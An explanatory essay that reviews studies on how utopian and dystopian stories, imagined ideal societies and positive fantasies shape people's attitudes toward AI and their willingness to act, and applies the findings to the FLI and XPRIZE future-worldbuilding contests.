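Bad futures with AI seem easier to picture than good ones. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none studying technical subjects. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, and asked separately what they expected to happen. The students described the bad futures fluently, often with help from films. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare or more security. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

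The gap supports FLI's complaint that hopeful pictures are scarce. It is weaker evidence that dystopias distort what people expect, because the students usually treated the films as fiction and thought only milder versions of the problems could become real. Interviews can't show that films caused the gap, which could also arise because, as Yelizarova thought, hopeful worlds are harder to build.

In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, hopeful and frightening messages about AI changed support for developing it only slightly. Some people saw a sentence about AI improving lives and others saw one about AI possibly ending humanity, both with images. Support was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among people who saw neither.

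Longer texts may have a larger effect. In a nationally representative experiment in May 2024, researchers randomly assigned 3,165 Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a parallel article on its risks, or only a short definition. The researchers concluded that such framing strongly influences people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. But they asked their questions right after the reading, and the articles covered jobs, healthcare and schools rather than whole future worlds. An earlier experiment in Belgium found that people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information they received.

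*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a packet of texts about AI. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society and was used to test whether a single reading session could shift attitudes at all. No packet described an equally dramatic good future, so the study can't compare the effects of fear and hope.

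Science fiction may not turn its audience against technology. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). This is only a correlation, and people who already like such ideas may seek out films about them.

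None of these studies tested FLI's point about probability. Researchers could test it by giving groups the same vivid story about an AI disaster, but telling some that the chance was one in ten and others that it was one in 10,000. If FLI is right, the groups would oppose AI almost equally. A warning can change a reader's opinion without distorting it, because the reader may have learned about a real danger. Frightening stories don't necessarily discourage action either. According to *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, people can strive to avoid a dystopia much as they strive towards a utopia.

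### Imagining an ideal society

The best evidence for the contests' hopeful claim comes from *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018). The paper starts from the sociologist Ruth Levitas's idea that utopias can make people want change, make them critical of the present, or give them somewhere pleasant to escape to.

In one experiment with 201 Americans, three groups wrote about their own ideal society, and a control group went straight to the questions. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to do things such as donating, volunteering, or talking to friends and family about the need for change. The people who wrote about an ideal society averaged 4.76, and the control group averaged 4.34.

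The difference between the two groups' averages was 0.34 standard deviations (a Cohen's d of 0.34), where the standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had imagined a utopia would be more willing to act roughly 60% of the time. The effect is modest, but the writing task was short and cost almost nothing.

The same people became less satisfied with their society (2.61 against 3.18) and less inclined to think its institutions fair, but no more interested in escaping into fantasy. FLI wanted to make people more positive about the future. These results suggest that imagining a more attractive future can also make the present look worse, which may be useful to an organisation that wants to change policy.

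A follow-up with 197 people tested whether the order in which they thought about the two societies mattered. People who described only their ideal society, or described it before the present one, were more willing to act than control groups who wrote about their ordinary lives or their current society. Those who described the present society before the ideal one were no more willing to act than the control groups.

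Fernando and colleagues measured intentions rather than actions, and it is easier to say you will volunteer than to do it. They also calculated that their two experiments had only a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. Experiments that small tend to overestimate the size of any effect they find.

### When imagining success saps energy

Other psychologists have found that pleasant daydreams can make people less likely to get what they want. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) describes four experiments with American students on fantasies where everything goes smoothly. Such a fantasy can be realistic, but the person hardly thinks about setbacks or effort.

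In the first experiment, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined looking good and being admired, while the others questioned whether the shoes would really be so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when the body prepares for effort, fell by about 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the first group and rose by about 0.2 in the second. The difference was small, and the type of fantasy explained about 2% of the variation between people.

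In the second experiment, Kappes and Oettingen told 50 students that they would write an essay and that the best one would win $200. Half imagined winning and everything going well, and the other half imagined that this might not happen. Those who imagined winning then rated their energy lower, at 2.18 out of 5 against 2.75 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

The earlier difference might have arisen because negative thoughts raised energy, not because positive thoughts lowered it, so the third experiment compared positive fantasies about the coming week with ordinary thoughts about it. The positive group again felt less energetic. A week later, it also reported having coped less well, although this difference was only just statistically significant. Nine of the 49 students, six of them from the positive group, did not return for the follow-up, which left a small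 sample.

In the fourth experiment, with 80 students, fantasies lowered energy more when they were about a pressing need. If the same is true of worries about AI, a story where everything turns out well might relax the people who worry most. But all four experiments were about personal wishes, not the future of society.

Gabriele Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting. A person first pictures the future they want and then the present reality that stands in its way, so that the present looks like something to overcome. A student might imagine a good exam result and then the evenings she usually spends watching television. On Oettingen's account, this works when people expect that they can succeed. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019) write in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* that the alternative, which they call indulging, makes people feel happy and accomplished but leads to low effort and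 little success. The British Psychological Society quotes Kappes and Oettingen as concluding that fantasies with obstacles, problems and setbacks should be more helpful.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on utopias, where people who only imagined an ideal society became as willing to act as people who also contrasted it with the present. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people asked to describe an ideal society compare it with their own without being told to. Another possibility is that the two groups of researchers measured different things, since someone can sincerely intend to volunteer and still have less energy to do it.

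### Which good future?

The content of the utopia also matters, in a way that is awkward for contests about advanced technology. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people a ready-made ideal society instead of asking them to invent one. One group imagined an ecologically friendly city with clean energy and just enough for everybody. Another imagined a technologically advanced city where robots and computers meet almost every human need and everyone is wealthy. A control group described an ordinary day.

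In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither the green city nor the high-tech city made the people who imagined it more motivated on average than the control group. But among people who imagined the green city, those who liked it more also wanted social change more (d = 0.89) and were more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. In the high-tech group, the link between liking the city and wanting change was weak and not statistically significant (d = 0.26). People also thought life in the high-tech city would be less warm and friendly than their own lives.

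A second experiment, with 288 people, suggested a reason. People who imagined the green city were more likely to agree that ordinary people could help create it, and this belief predicted how much they wanted to protect the environment. The researchers think people see advanced technology as something that will arrive anyway, or as a job for scientists.

The comparison favoured the green city because several of the measures concerned the environment. If the high-tech city had made someone want to study engineering, the questionnaires would have missed it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest measuring donations to scientific organisations in future.

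In a study across several countries, people placed their ideal levels of qualities such as freedom, health and technological progress at about 70% to 80% of the maximum. This suggests that Yelizarova's modest aim of showing non-dystopian futures may suit more people than showing a world of unlimited abundance.

### How long a story's effect lasts

Experiments on fiction are a better guide than experiments on imagining to how people will react to a hopeful world they read about or watch, because they have not imagined that world themselves. The closest evidence is about climate fiction. *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (Weber, 2024) describes an experiment for which Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a professor of English, and his colleagues recruited more than 2,000 Americans. One group read a story by Paolo Bacigalupi set in a future American Southwest ravaged by climate change. Another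 read a story by Helen Simpson in which a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist talk on a plane. A third read a story unrelated to the environment.

Both climate stories made readers more worried about global warming and more likely to think it would harm them personally, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction*. This happened partly because readers felt absorbed in the story and sometimes because they identified with its characters. A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. A small effect could have remained, but the researchers concluded that the persuasion had faded.

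Schneider-Mayerson and his colleagues expect novels to have stronger and longer-lasting effects than short stories, though they did not test this. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* reports that Schneider-Mayerson has also argued for a constant flow of climate stories in many forms.

Neither story depicted a good future, so the experiment can't show whether hope persuades better than fear. An earlier survey of 161 readers, Schneider-Mayerson's *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (2018), gives a hint. He found that most climate fiction left readers with intensely negative feelings about the subject, which he thought could discourage them from getting involved. He also found that greater awareness was only as useful as the ideas about effective action that readers came across elsewhere.

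*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested personalised, emotional, AI-written letters about climate change on parents. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The letters increased readers' empathy, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that readers behaved differently. They noted that a single letter might not be enough.

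### Timelines, films and obstacles

Contest entrants resemble the people in the experiments who described their own utopias, except that entrants choose to take part and may work for weeks. The audience resembles the people who read somebody else's story or imagined a city designed by researchers. On this evidence, a contest is more likely to motivate its entrants than its audience, although FLI most needed to reach the audience.

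FLI's format came fairly close to mental contrasting for those entrants, mainly because of its prompts. A team can't explain how its world avoided an arms race without thinking about why one might happen. The timeline contributed less, because a team could fill all 48 events between 2022 and 2045 with good news, such as treaties and cures, without mentioning an obstacle.

The order of work may matter too. In the experiment on utopias, thinking about the present first failed to motivate people. A team that started in 2022 and wrote forwards would have worked in that order, while a team that decided what 2045 looked like and then asked what stood in the way would have followed Oettingen's. Yelizarova's advice to let the answers shape the timeline pointed towards the second approach. All of this is inference, since nobody compared the two ways of writing an entry.

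A larger difference is that mental contrasting uses obstacles the person can do something about. An entrant who writes that governments sign a treaty in 2038 has found an obstacle and a solution, but governments, not the entrant, would have to act on them. In most of the winning worlds, officials, researchers or companies keep AI safe. Readers might like such a world and still see no part in it for themselves, as seems to have happened with the high-tech city. FLI could have asked each team what someone like them could do in the following year.

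A three-minute film needs some difficulty to hold attention, and XPRIZE's brief allowed danger and human costs, but the difficulty need not be an obstacle to reaching the future the film shows. In "The Gifted", the difficulty is a boy's grief. Identifying with characters helped the climate stories persuade people, but viewers may identify with the boy without thinking about any real obstacle to safe AI.

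Schneider-Mayerson argues for a constant flow of stories, and Diamandis's plan to put all the trailers on YouTube fits that better than a single film would. But every entry had to show a hopeful future made possible by technology, and people may again assume that scientists will deliver it without their help. A film that showed neighbours, voters or nurses changing how their town used AI might avoid this.

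Success also means different things to the two organisers. FLI hoped that depictions of good futures would lead people to help bring them about, whereas Diamandis also wanted to calm a fear of AI that he thought would cause unrest. A film could calm its viewers without prompting them to act. If Kappes and Oettingen's results extend to films about society, the most reassuring films might leave people with less energy to act.
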